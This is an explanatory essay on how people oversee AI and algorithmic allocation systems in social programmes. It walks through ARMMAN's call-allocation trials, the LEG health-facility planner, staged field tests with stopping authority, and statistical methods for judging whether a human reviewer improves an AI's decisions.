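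Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading rural health posts to offer services such as childbirth and postnatal care, but it can afford only some of the upgrades each year. An algorithm can search for the sites that would bring care within reach of the most people. Officials and local experts know about terrain and politics, which they explain in words. Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, developed a framework called LEG (Large language model and Extended Greedy) to combine the algorithm with this knowledge.

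LEG begins with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the site that extends coverage to the most additional people. This method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. A language model then reads the expert advice and adjusts how many upgrades each district gets, moving at most two facilities at a time. A second greedy algorithm picks the exact sites, following the district numbers where it can, but two settings between 0 and 1 limit how much coverage it may give up. The setting α is the share of picks that must pass a coverage test, and β is how close their added coverage must come to that of the best site available anywhere.

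In an example from the paper, the advice assigns all three upgrades to district 1, with α at 0.25 and β at 0.5. The best site in district 1 would add 4 units of population, and the best site in district 2 would add 10. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the algorithm overrides the advice and picks the site in district 2. This pick satisfies the coverage test, so the algorithm follows the advice on its next pick and chooses a site that adds 4 instead of one that adds 8.

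The final plan is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible coverage. With both settings at 1, that is 63%, as before. With both at 0.9 it is about 56%, and with the settings in the example it is 12%. These are worst cases, and Trabelsi and colleagues report that coverage stayed high in experiments with data from the Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz regions. But whoever picks α and β decides how many people the ministry may leave without nearby care to follow its experts. The ministry should make that decision, and it would need to see how the settings affect coverage in numbers of people.

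Trabelsi and colleagues also report that the plans came to fit the expert advice much better. They measured this by having a language model write a scoring function for each sentence of advice, then adding up the scores. They describe the result as a proxy for human evaluation. Language models therefore both proposed the changes and defined what counted as following the advice. If they misread a sentence the same way in both steps, the score would still go up.

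The scoring functions use only the number of upgrades in each district. If an expert warns that the rains cut off a particular site, moving the upgrade to a better site in the same district would not change the score, even though LEG is meant to capture this kind of advice. The experts who wrote the advice could check such cases on a map of the plan.

A second tool for the same ministry gives experts a different role. The Health Access Resource Planner (HARP), described in *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (Choo, Trabelsi et al., 2025), plans upgrades over several years when future budgets are uncertain. One of its algorithms starts from the experts' recommendations for a single round of upgrades and improves on them, with a worst-case guarantee. HARP's plans must also meet a target share for each region at every stage, so no region waits indefinitely while others get all the upgrades.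 Officials can debate a regional share much more easily than a value of β. But the algorithm measures improvement by population coverage, and an expert may have recommended a site for a reason that coverage does not capture.

### What language models favour

When an instruction leaves a choice open, the language model's own tendencies can determine the result. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having each assign tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. Each task represented an opportunity to work. Giving most tasks to the most able recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them out was fairer. The study measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means that every recipient got the same number of tasks.

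Most models favoured efficiency. Their fairness scores ranged from 0.42 for GPT-5-High to 0.64 for Kimi-K2, while assigning tasks at random would have scored 0.82. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest so far beat all 20 models on a combined score for fairness and efficiency.

The wording of the instructions also changed the results. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average but reduced efficiency. A manager would probably never see these instructions, although they can affect who gets help.

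This evidence is only indirect for systems like ARMMAN's, because the recipients were programs, newer models have since replaced those tested, and a solver does the allocating in Kong and colleagues' workflow. But an agent that turns "slightly" into a number makes a similar trade-off between total benefit and equal shares. The results are a good reason to have a person set that number, or at least see it.

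### Is choosing from a menu real control?

The last step of Kong and colleagues' workflow draws on *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), which studies small menus of policies. Staff may not know which fairness rule they want until they see what each rule does. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules all belong to the family of generalised p-means. If a policy gives *N* groups the scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its value is ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ)/*N*)^(1/*p*). At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off group's score counts.

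The algorithm builds a menu of policies, so staff don't have to choose a value of *p*. For any *p*, at least one policy on the menu achieves a guaranteed fraction of the best possible value. With ARMMAN's data, a single well-chosen policy reached at least 92% of the best value for every *p*, two reached 98% and seven reached almost 100%. Seven policies picked at random reached only 67%. Bar charts in one display show how each of three policies affects women of different ages and levels of education, so a manager could see who gains without knowing what *p* means.

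This makes the menu much better than an arbitrary selection, but the guarantee covers only options that someone has already created. In the ARMMAN experiment, Kim and colleagues drew the menu from a fixed set of trained policies for choosing whom to call. A menu could score 100% and still not include an option to change the hour of the messages. The experiments were purely numerical and didn't test whether managers would understand the charts or make better choices with them.

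A menu written by an agent may lack this guarantee. Suppose the agent answers the request about less-educated women with three candidates that add 2, 3 and 5 points for low education. The added points cancel, so all three produce the same call list. The manager's choice makes no difference, even though the candidates look like mild, medium and strong versions of the priority.

A manager who chooses from a menu can still have real control if they can reject every option, ask for a missing one and see what each would change. People often find it easier to judge a finished plan than to specify one in advance, and even a manager who could write the formulas might prefer to choose from a menu. But the agent alone should not decide what the comparison shows. ARMMAN could require every menu to state how many calls each group would gain or lose compared with the current list, which would be zero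 for every group under all three candidates above.

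## How do people oversee a field test?

A manager can compare call lists to see whom a new plan would reach, but only a field test can show whether reaching those women does any good. Perrault and colleagues end their projects with such a test because every model simplifies reality, and they compare the new system with the organisation's previous practice.

An organisation can introduce an AI system in steps, so that a mistake affects few people before someone notices it. The system first plans for simulated people. Next, in shadow running, it makes recommendations from live data, but nobody acts on them. The organisation then runs a small trial, followed by a wider rollout, and monitors the system for as long as it is in use.

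Someone needs the power to stop at each step. The papers on ARMMAN's trials cover consent and ethics approval, but they set out no rule for ending a trial early. A programme like ARMMAN's could divide the power like this:

| Step | Who could stop it | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Researchers or the programme manager | The plan breaks a rule, leaves out a group or does no better than random calls |
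| Shadow running | The programme manager, advised by health workers | The lists contain many dead numbers or women who have left the programme |
| Small trial | The programme manager or the ethics board | Women complain or are distressed, or engagement falls clearly below that of the comparison group |
| Wider rollout | The head of the organisation | Results in a new region fall short, or staff cannot keep up with the calls |
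| Monitoring | The programme manager, with researchers on call | The lists or the women's responses change suddenly |

The researchers shouldn't be the only people who can halt calls, because they have a stake in finishing the trial, and health workers are usually the first to hear of harm. When ARMMAN later phoned women for a health survey, some could not take part because they had lost the pregnancy. A cheerful call about the baby would be cruel to them. A health worker who learns of such a call should be able to halt similar ones that day, without waiting for a statistical test.

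Stopping early because the results look good requires more caution. If researchers test the difference every week and stop the first time it is significant at the 5% level, their chance of declaring a useless system successful is well above 5%. They need to decide before the trial how often to check the results and how large a difference would justify stopping.

### Simulation and shadow running

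People can use simulations to reject some bad plans before they affect anyone. Mate and colleagues simulated a simple rule that calls whoever would gain most in the coming week. The simulated groups mixed women who miss messages now and then but return unaided with women who may leave for good once they stop. The rule did worse than calling women at random, while the bandit did well throughout. This mattered because about 48% of the women in the real trial had less than a 20% chance of resuming in a given week without a call.

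These simulated women were only sets of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues propose having language models play the beneficiaries, using descriptions of their age, gender and location. Researchers might also need to train the models further on past records. With such a simulation, they could test situations missing from the records, such as a new kind of message, and ask each simulated woman for her reasons.

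Little direct evidence shows that simulated beneficiaries behave like real ones. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) says that earlier simulations mostly covered areas with visible outcomes, quick feedback or clear goals, and that it is unclear whether language-model agents reproduce the security and privacy patterns found in studies of people. ARMMAN's outcomes are only partly visible, since its records show whether a woman listened but not why she stopped.

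*What People Almost Did* (2026) gives an example very close to ARMMAN's work. One pregnant woman misses an automated health call because she shares a phone with her household, and another doesn't answer because she distrusts the call. A simulation can reproduce both missed calls and still get the reasons wrong. Health officials might then choose the wrong remedy, since the first woman may need another way to receive the information and the second may need more outreach. The paper proposes checking whether a simulated person's situation, reasoning and action fit together. This check would catch contradictions, but a language model can give a coherent reason that no real woman has.

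A recommendation may also depend on hidden assumptions that do not hold where people will use it, as *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), a paper on scientific simulators, warns. For ARMMAN, the critical assumption is how much a call helps. If the simulator assumes that calls help everyone, it will favour any plan that makes more calls.

Researchers could check a simulator against ARMMAN's finished trials. They could give it the registration details and early listening records of women in the 2021 trial, then see whether it predicts what happened next. It should reproduce both the decline among women who got no calls and the very small benefit of calling in enrolment order. A simulator that passed would be useful for screening out plans that exceed the budget, neglect a group or fail when listening habits change. It could not replace a trial of a new kind of call, because the records contain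 no responses to one.

Shadow running also exposes faults in the real system. SAHELI's weekly list passed through a cloud database before it reached the health workers' app, so errors could enter a correct list on the way. Verma and colleagues report that ARMMAN had to be equally involved in checking the outputs, and that problems found in the process led to better documentation and tighter test goals.

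Shadow lists can provide a comparison for a trial, but they cannot show by themselves whether calls work. The health survey in *Beyond Listenership*, described earlier, relied on such lists, which the algorithm drew up each week for the control group.

### The 2021 ARMMAN trial

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women who had joined mMitra in February and March 2021 into three groups. All of them kept receiving the automated messages and could still request a call. In each of two groups, ARMMAN's staff also phoned an average of 225 women a week, chosen by the bandit in one group and in order of enrolment in the other. Over the seven-week trial, which began on 26 April 2021, the staff called about 20% of the women in each of these two groups.

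The staff encouraged women to keep listening and dealt with their complaints. They did not know which group each woman was in, so they could not try harder with those the AI had chosen. Because they worked through the lists as given, the trial tested the system's choices and not anyone's review of them.

The main outcome was the cumulative drop in engagement. For each week, the researchers compared whether a woman was listening with whether she had been at the start, and added up the differences. A woman who was listening at the start and missed two later weeks adds two to the total, while one who was not listening at the start but listened in three later weeks subtracts three.

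| Group | Women | Calls from ARMMAN | Engagement drops prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7,668 | About 225 a week | 622 |
| Order of enrolment | 7,668 | The same number | 101 |
| No calls from ARMMAN | 7,667 | None | Baseline, with 1,944 drops |

The bandit group had 32.0% fewer drops than the group without calls (p = 0.044). Calling in order of enrolment reduced drops by 5.2%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.740).

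The absolute gain was modest. With roughly 1,575 calls in each group, the bandit prevented one lost week of listening for every two or three calls, compared with one for about every 16 calls made in enrolment order. Both figures probably understate the benefit, since women phoned near the end had little time to respond before the trial closed.

*Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) later gave a higher estimate of the bandit's benefit. Many women would have been treated the same in either group, but their listening still affected the total of whichever group they were assigned to by chance. The method averages results across these women to remove some of this chance variation. It estimated that the bandit prevented 815 drops, although nobody knows the true number.

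### Was it the algorithm or the calls?

The 32% figure combines the effect of phoning women at all with the effect of choosing well whom to phone. Comparing the bandit group with the enrolment-order group isolates the effect of choosing, because both groups got the same number of calls. The bandit group had 28.3% fewer drops, with a p-value of 0.098. Mate and colleagues count this as significant at the 10% level, but it is not significant at the more usual 5% level. So the trial gives stronger evidence that AI-chosen calls work better than no calls than that they work better than calls made from ARMMAN's simple list.

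The second trial, described earlier, also supports this. Each version of the algorithm chose 300 women a week for six weeks, but the one trained to produce good schedules prevented about three times as many drops as the one trained for accurate predictions. Because the number of calls was the same, the choice of women seems to have mattered a great deal.

Trials like these are difficult to analyse. Standard tests assume that each woman's result is independent of the others', but when calls are scarce, whether one woman gets a call depends on how the others rank. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, developed a method that allows for this and reanalysed the second trial. They compare the women who were selected for calls with the women in the control group whom the same algorithm would have selected:

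effect of a call = average result of selected women in the AI group − average result of matching women in the control group

The older method compared everyone in the two groups, so on average it measured the effect of a call multiplied by the share of women selected. If a call adds one week of listening and 20% of women are selected, the group average rises by only 0.2 weeks, and chance variation among the other 80% can easily hide that increase.

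In the second trial, the staff phoned 60% of the women in each AI group. Over ten weeks, Boehmer and colleagues could not establish that calls had a positive average effect with the accuracy-trained version. For the better version, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was around zero. But the women it chose in the first weeks benefited significantly from their calls. The effects also seemed to last over 25 weeks of follow-up.

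This makes sense if the algorithm puts the women who gain most near the top of its list. A manager deciding whether to pay for more calls should ask how much the next 100 would add, since the average for the first 100 may be much higher. The new method also makes smaller trials practical, because it can detect an effect without calls to most of a group. But it measures only what calls do for the women the algorithm picks, so testing whether another rule would pick better still requires a group in which that rule decides who gets calls.

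### Did the women's health improve?

The later study in *Beyond Listenership* measured health, which the 2021 trial did not. It assigned 34,453 women to AI-chosen calls or no calls. Listening rose by 3.6% among the selected women after they were phoned and fell by 8.5% among the matching women who were not phoned. The phoned women also did better on taking calcium and knowing their baby's birth weight.

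Those two results came from 22 comparisons of survey answers. If the calls had no effect, about one of the 22 would reach the 5% significance level by chance. The main analysis also covers only the first two of three monthly groups of recruits. The researchers found no significant health benefit in the third group, which they plausibly attribute to women in that group already listening more.

Another difficulty is that the researchers surveyed only women who had answered the call, but did not select the control women this way. Of the 4,495 women chosen for a call, 3,469 answered. People who answer a call from a health programme may be more likely to take their calcium anyway. The researchers matched the two groups on the algorithm's ranking score to make them more alike, but the score may not reflect how willing a woman is to answer.

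Even if the health gains are real, the study does not show that the algorithm caused them, because no group received calls chosen by another method. ARMMAN has good evidence that AI-chosen calls increase listening, weaker evidence that they change health behaviour, and none from these trials that the AI's list improves health more than a list made by a simpler method would.

### Rangers and peer leaders

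Rangers carry out the field tests of PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, and measure the results. PAWS divides a park into one-kilometre squares, predicts where poachers will set snares and plans patrols. In the first test that Perrault and colleagues describe, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park went to two areas that they seldom patrolled but PAWS had marked as likely hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months.

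In a longer test, rangers spent eight months patrolling 27 areas, some rated high-risk and others low-risk. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. Kong and colleagues report that AI-planned patrols have increased snare detection fivefold in national parks.

The best feature of the eight-month test is that rangers also searched low-risk areas. If they had visited only predicted hotspots, nobody could have told whether the rest of the park had just as many snares. But rangers can miss snares, and they may have searched the high-risk areas more carefully if they knew how PAWS had rated them. Finding snares also doesn't prove that fewer animals are killed, which is the goal.

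In Los Angeles, homeless young people carried out the test, which aimed to spread information about HIV prevention through their friendships. An algorithm called HEALER chose which of them social workers would train as peer leaders. The usual approach is to choose those with the most friends, who may all know the same people.

The pilot worked with communities of 60 young people at different centres and trained 12 in each as peer leaders. With HEALER, the information reached about 75% of the others, compared with 25% under the usual approach. Between 30% and 40% started testing for HIV, compared with none under the usual approach. Both approaches used peer leaders, so the comparison is evidence about the algorithm itself. However, the communities were small, and differences between the centres could explain part of the gap. Kong and colleagues report that a larger study with about 750 young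 people also found significant reductions in HIV risk behaviour compared with traditional methods.

Some peer leaders could not take part because they had been arrested or had gone to stay with relatives, so HEALER chose leaders in weekly batches and adjusted after learning who had come. HEALER also required social workers to spend weeks mapping every friendship. A later version, CHANGE, surveyed only 18% of the young people and did as well in field tests. An organisation could reasonably stop a successful trial if it lacks the staff time to continue, and CHANGE removed much of that work.

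### Monitoring after the rollout

A system that passed its trial can fail later because its users or their behaviour change. In a small example from *Beyond Listenership*, women who registered in December 2023 listened more than those who had registered in October and November, even without calls. A programme that began using AI-chosen calls that December might have credited the AI with the rise.

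Keeping a small comparison group helps avoid this mistake. ARMMAN could choose a few of its weekly calls at random or in order of enrolment and check whether the AI's choices still do better. If listening falls among everyone, the cause probably lies outside the algorithm. If only the AI's advantage shrinks, its estimates may be out of date.

Zhao and colleagues propose a monitoring agent that would detect shifts and call in human experts, possibly from the non-profit, to review the predictions and decisions. Developers could then retrain the model, giving recent data more weight. Zhao and colleagues do not say how large a shift should trigger a review or who can suspend the system in the meantime.

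The agent should call different people depending on what changed. If listening drops sharply overnight in one district, health workers or the phone company can say whether the network is down, and retraining on that week's data would make the model worse. If the programme starts enrolling women from a new region, the programme manager needs to decide whether the old priorities still fit. In a wildlife park, the patrols themselves may have caused poachers to move, so rangers and researchers would need to examine the new pattern together.

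Retraining can also introduce errors, a problem Perrault and colleagues encountered in a tuberculosis programme in Mumbai. Patients who missed doses often started taking their medicine again because a health worker had visited them, but the data did not record these visits. A model trained on such data could treat missed doses as a good sign. An agent that retrains a model automatically could make the same error, so someone who knows what the staff have been doing should check the data first.

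While people investigate, ARMMAN could call women in order of enrolment instead. A week or two of less useful calls would do little harm, so ARMMAN can reasonably suspend the system on fairly weak evidence of a fault.

### How many AI agents reach the field?

Most published work on AI agents for social good has not reached a field test. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers from 2015 to 2026, covering both language-model agents and older systems of interacting agents. Only 28 reported any deployment or small test, and five of those were field deployments. By main method of evaluation, five of the 112 papers were field studies, 36 were conceptual and 30 relied on simulation.

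The survey also found that 82 papers named no place where the system would operate. Another 16 gave only a broad setting such as "global", and 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. Papers on peace, justice and public institutions were the least likely to name a particular setting, with one paper in 39 doing so. It is hard to say who could stop a trial if the designers have not said which agency would run it or whom it would affect.

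The counts are approximate. The labels came from titles and abstracts, so a paper that mentioned its field test only in the main text would count as having none. Language models labelled 62 papers and one of the researchers labelled 50. The researcher and each model agreed on whether a system had been deployed or tested in 70% of the cases they both labelled, although that sample deliberately included papers on which the models disagreed. The figure for missing places is more reliable, because the researchers checked those labels by hand for all 112 papers.

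Nemkova and colleagues also found little systematic discussion of failures or of systems that teams decided not to deploy. They ask journals and conferences to reward such accounts. ARMMAN's result for calls made in order of enrolment shows why these accounts are useful, because it gives other non-profits that phone people in that order a reason to check whether the calls achieve anything.

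## How can one tell whether a human reviewer improves decisions?

None of ARMMAN's trials tested a human reviewer, because the health workers could not change the AI's list. To find out whether a reviewer would help, ARMMAN would need to compare three ways of choosing the women: a supervisor chooses without AI, the AI chooses alone, or a supervisor corrects the AI's list. Using both the supervisor and the AI is justified only if the corrected list produces better results than either one alone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends also testing a selective system, which passes some cases on or asks for more information.

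Records of whether a reviewer was present, whether they liked the system, and how often they overrode it don't show whether the reviewer improved decisions, though they are much easier to collect than evidence that does.

### Presence, satisfaction and override rates

The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that just including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. In a recruitment example from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, software scores job applicants and sorts them into colours. A hiring manager weighs the successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers, and may look at some of the "amber" candidates, but rejects the "red" ones with a click. This manager might notice an unsuitable applicant with a high score, but would never find a good applicant with a low one.

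Reviewers' satisfaction with their work can also mislead. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but there is no reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be in those tests. Faas and colleagues argue convincingly that reviewers need engaging work to stay attentive for long periods, but a satisfied reviewer can still miss errors.

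Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* why the override rate is hard to interpret. They ran a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or demands a cash deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks the person poses, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the 1,891 cases.

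The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge had seen it and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge had not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone would overstate how often the judge was following the formula.

Frequent overrides can be a warning sign. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes research at 15 service-sector firms that used job tests. Managers who seemed to make more exceptions to the test results hired people who did worse on average.

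### When review raises accuracy

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend approving or refusing each claim, and a reviewer then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Three numbers determine whether the review raises accuracy:

- *e*, the AI's error rate, is the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *H*, the reviewer's hit rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides.
- *F*, the reviewer's false-alarm rate, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides.

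In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong output makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Review therefore corrects a share *eH* of all cases and spoils a share (1 − *e*)*F*. It raises accuracy only if

*eH* > (1 − *e*)*F*.

Farah and Gita are two invented reviewers who each check 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Farah | Gita |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
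| Right outputs overridden, out of 900 | 90 | 60 |
| Hit rate *H* | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy after review | 87% | 93% |

Farah catches most of the AI's errors but still does more harm than good. Correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so even with a low false-alarm rate, Farah overrides many correct ones. The office could not tell Farah and Gita apart by their override rates.

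For yes-or-no decisions, the formula means that a reviewer improves on the AI's decisions only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. Farah's share is 40% and Gita's is 60%. Because the final decision differs from the AI's output only where the reviewer overrode it, the office can compare the AI alone with the AI plus reviewer by checking 150 overrides instead of 1,000 cases. But these checks would not reveal the errors that the reviewers let through, 40 for Farah and 10 for Gita.

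A reviewer who improves decisions now may make them worse once the AI improves. If the office buys a better AI that is wrong in only 5% of cases, and Gita's two rates stay the same, she will correct 45 errors per 1,000 cases but spoil about 63 right outputs. Accuracy will fall from 95% to about 93%. The office would therefore have to measure her work again after any large change to the AI.

When a decision has more than two options, *H* should count only the overrides that lead to a right decision, because a reviewer can replace one wrong choice with another. For example, an ARMMAN supervisor who removes a woman with a dead phone number might replace her with someone whom a call cannot help.

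### Noticing an error and acting on it

Farah could be doing badly because she cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones or because she overrides them on too little evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose distinguishing these causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect a signal, such as a faint tone, in background noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI.

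The theory assumes that each case arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion varies from case to case along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong outputs sits higher than the curve for right ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. A reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d′* of 0.

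- Farah: *d′* = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53
- Gita: *d′* = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.067) = 1.28 + 1.50 = 2.78

Gita is much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but Farah's score is well above 0, so she can also tell them apart to some extent. Her results also depend on her threshold, which is how suspicious she must be before she intervenes.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for overriding the AI as a ratio. If all errors are equally bad and the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. Farah's rates imply that she overrides at a ratio of about 2.2. If she waited for a ratio of 9, she would override about 25 wrong outputs and 13 right ones, and accuracy would rise to about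 91%. She would not need to get better at judging claims, but she would let through three-quarters of the AI's errors.

The office should therefore try different remedies for the two problems. Practice on difficult claims might raise *d′*, while telling Farah how seldom the AI is wrong might be enough to raise her threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of how people take advice, in which accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

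A change to the software can also shift how much evidence people require, without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because two designs can score alike on both and still differ in this threshold.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula so far treats every error alike. If *B* is the benefit of correcting a wrong output and *C* is the harm of making a correct one wrong, review is worthwhile when *eHB* > (1 − *e*)*FC*. For Farah, 60*B* must exceed 90*C*, so *B* must be more than 1.5 times *C*.

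Suppose all the AI's errors are refusals of people who qualify, and all Farah's mistaken overrides pay people who don't. If the office considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment, her review does good even though it lowers accuracy. If her mistaken overrides are also wrongful refusals, her review does harm. The office therefore has to measure *H* and *F* separately for approvals and refusals.

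The two kinds of error often harm different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of small loans, where the lender loses money if a borrower defaults, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant who would have repaid. A lender that decides alone how much weight to give each error will tend to undervalue the applicant's loss.

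Review also takes time. At five minutes per claim, Gita spends 83 hours to get 30 more right decisions, or nearly three hours for each. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a wrongful refusal of benefits, but probably too much for improving a list of phone calls. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI tools that speed up work. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

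### Seeded errors

To calculate *H* and *F*, an evaluator has to know which outputs were wrong. The most direct way to ensure this is to seed the outputs with known errors. Airports routinely do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The ICO's *Human review* guidance suggests a form of "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

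Seeded errors are especially useful when real errors are rare. If one recommendation in 200 is seriously wrong, an evaluator would have to check about 10,000 recommendations to find 50 such errors, but could write 50 in a few days.

However, a test with few seeds gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which examines the airport method, recommends combining data over many trials and using a large library of items that represent the real threats. If a reviewer catches every seed in a small test, *d′* can't be calculated, because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5/11, or 0.95.

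Seeded errors are also artificial, which is a larger problem. A made-up claim with an impossible date of birth is easier to catch than a plausible recommendation based on an outdated record. Seeding also makes errors more common. Airport screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less ready to raise an alarm. A test with many seeded errors may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers normally catch. If a reviewer misses a seeded error, the software has to stop it before it affects a real person.

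### Checking by other experts

Experts can instead decide a sample of real cases again. They should not know what the AI recommended or what the reviewer decided, since either could influence them. Lijo recommends checking work done with and without AI in the same way, because people make mistakes without AI too.

Experts often disagree, but dropping the claims on which two experts differ could leave mostly easy ones, on which the AI and the reviewer both do well. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how much a similar selection can raise a system's measured accuracy. Eight set-ups of the same language model, GPT-4o, sorted about 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. One set-up agreed with the human coders' labels on 69.6% of the questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, its accuracy rose to 79.0%, although none of its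 answers had changed.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders gave a different one. Experts who trained together or follow the same outdated manual can also share a mistake. The office should report how often its experts disagreed and recalculate the results using each expert's answers. If Gita improves accuracy by one expert's standard and lowers it by the other's, the office needs to settle its policy before judging her.

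### Logs of time and edits

Logs cost almost nothing and cover every case. They can prove that review did not happen, for example if someone approved 200 claims in three minutes, but they are much weaker evidence that it did.

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One spends 34 minutes checking it against the sources and corrects two wrong figures. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive. Lijo also gave AI reviewers drafts to check and told them that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did. Compared with when they knew the true rate, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. The experiment did not test people, but it shows how work can become faster and worse at the same time.

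Counts of edits have a similar weakness, since a reviewer can rewrite every sentence of a case summary and miss the wrong income figure.

Logs can also omit errors that never reached a reviewer. Many systems send reviewers only the outputs the AI seems unsure about. Yorke simulated one such rule and found that it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. If a rule flags half of the AI's errors and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the whole process catches only 45% of the errors, but an evaluation limited to flagged cases would report 90%.

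### Trials and natural experiments

Evaluators can learn how a reviewer would decide without the AI by hiding its output in randomly chosen cases, as in the bail trial. Re-checking decisions cannot show this. The software still records what the AI would have recommended, so evaluators can compare the reviewer alone, the AI alone, and the reviewer with the AI.

This design assumes that seeing the AI in one case does not affect how a person handles the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, doubt this, because people can come to trust a tool too much, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when it is right. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

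They propose randomising the reviewers instead. Some always see the AI's output, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. Researchers can then separate the effect of first seeing the AI from the effect of getting used to it. In an invented example, AI might raise caseworkers' accuracy by 4 points at first, while months of habit lower it by 6, for an overall loss of 2 points. A one-week trial would make the system look beneficial because it would end before the decline appeared. Decisions by reviewers who stop seeing the output also show whether they have lost skills they will need when the AI fails. This design requires many reviewers, and a small non-profit may have only three.

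Natural experiments don't require assigning anyone to decide with or without the AI. If the AI goes down for a week, an agency can compare that week's decisions with those made before and after. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite studies that used gradual roll-outs or compared people just above and just below an algorithm's cut-off score. But an outage may come in an unusually busy week, and reviewers who have relied on AI for a year may do worse without it than people who never had it.

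Outcome trials measure what ultimately matters, such as whether more eligible families receive money or fewer children come to harm. They need many cases because a reviewer changes only a minority of decisions. Even if the office could establish the right answer in every case, it would need about 1,350 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 93%. If the outcome improved by only half as much, the office would need roughly four times as many. An outcome trial alone cannot show why a reviewer failed to help. The reviewer may have missed the errors, or found them but lacked the authority to act.

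### When the decision hides the result

In many social services, the decision determines which results can be observed. A court learns whether people return for their hearing only if it releases them, and a child-welfare agency learns what is happening in a home only if it investigates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour encountered it while working with a lender. When loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when they had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

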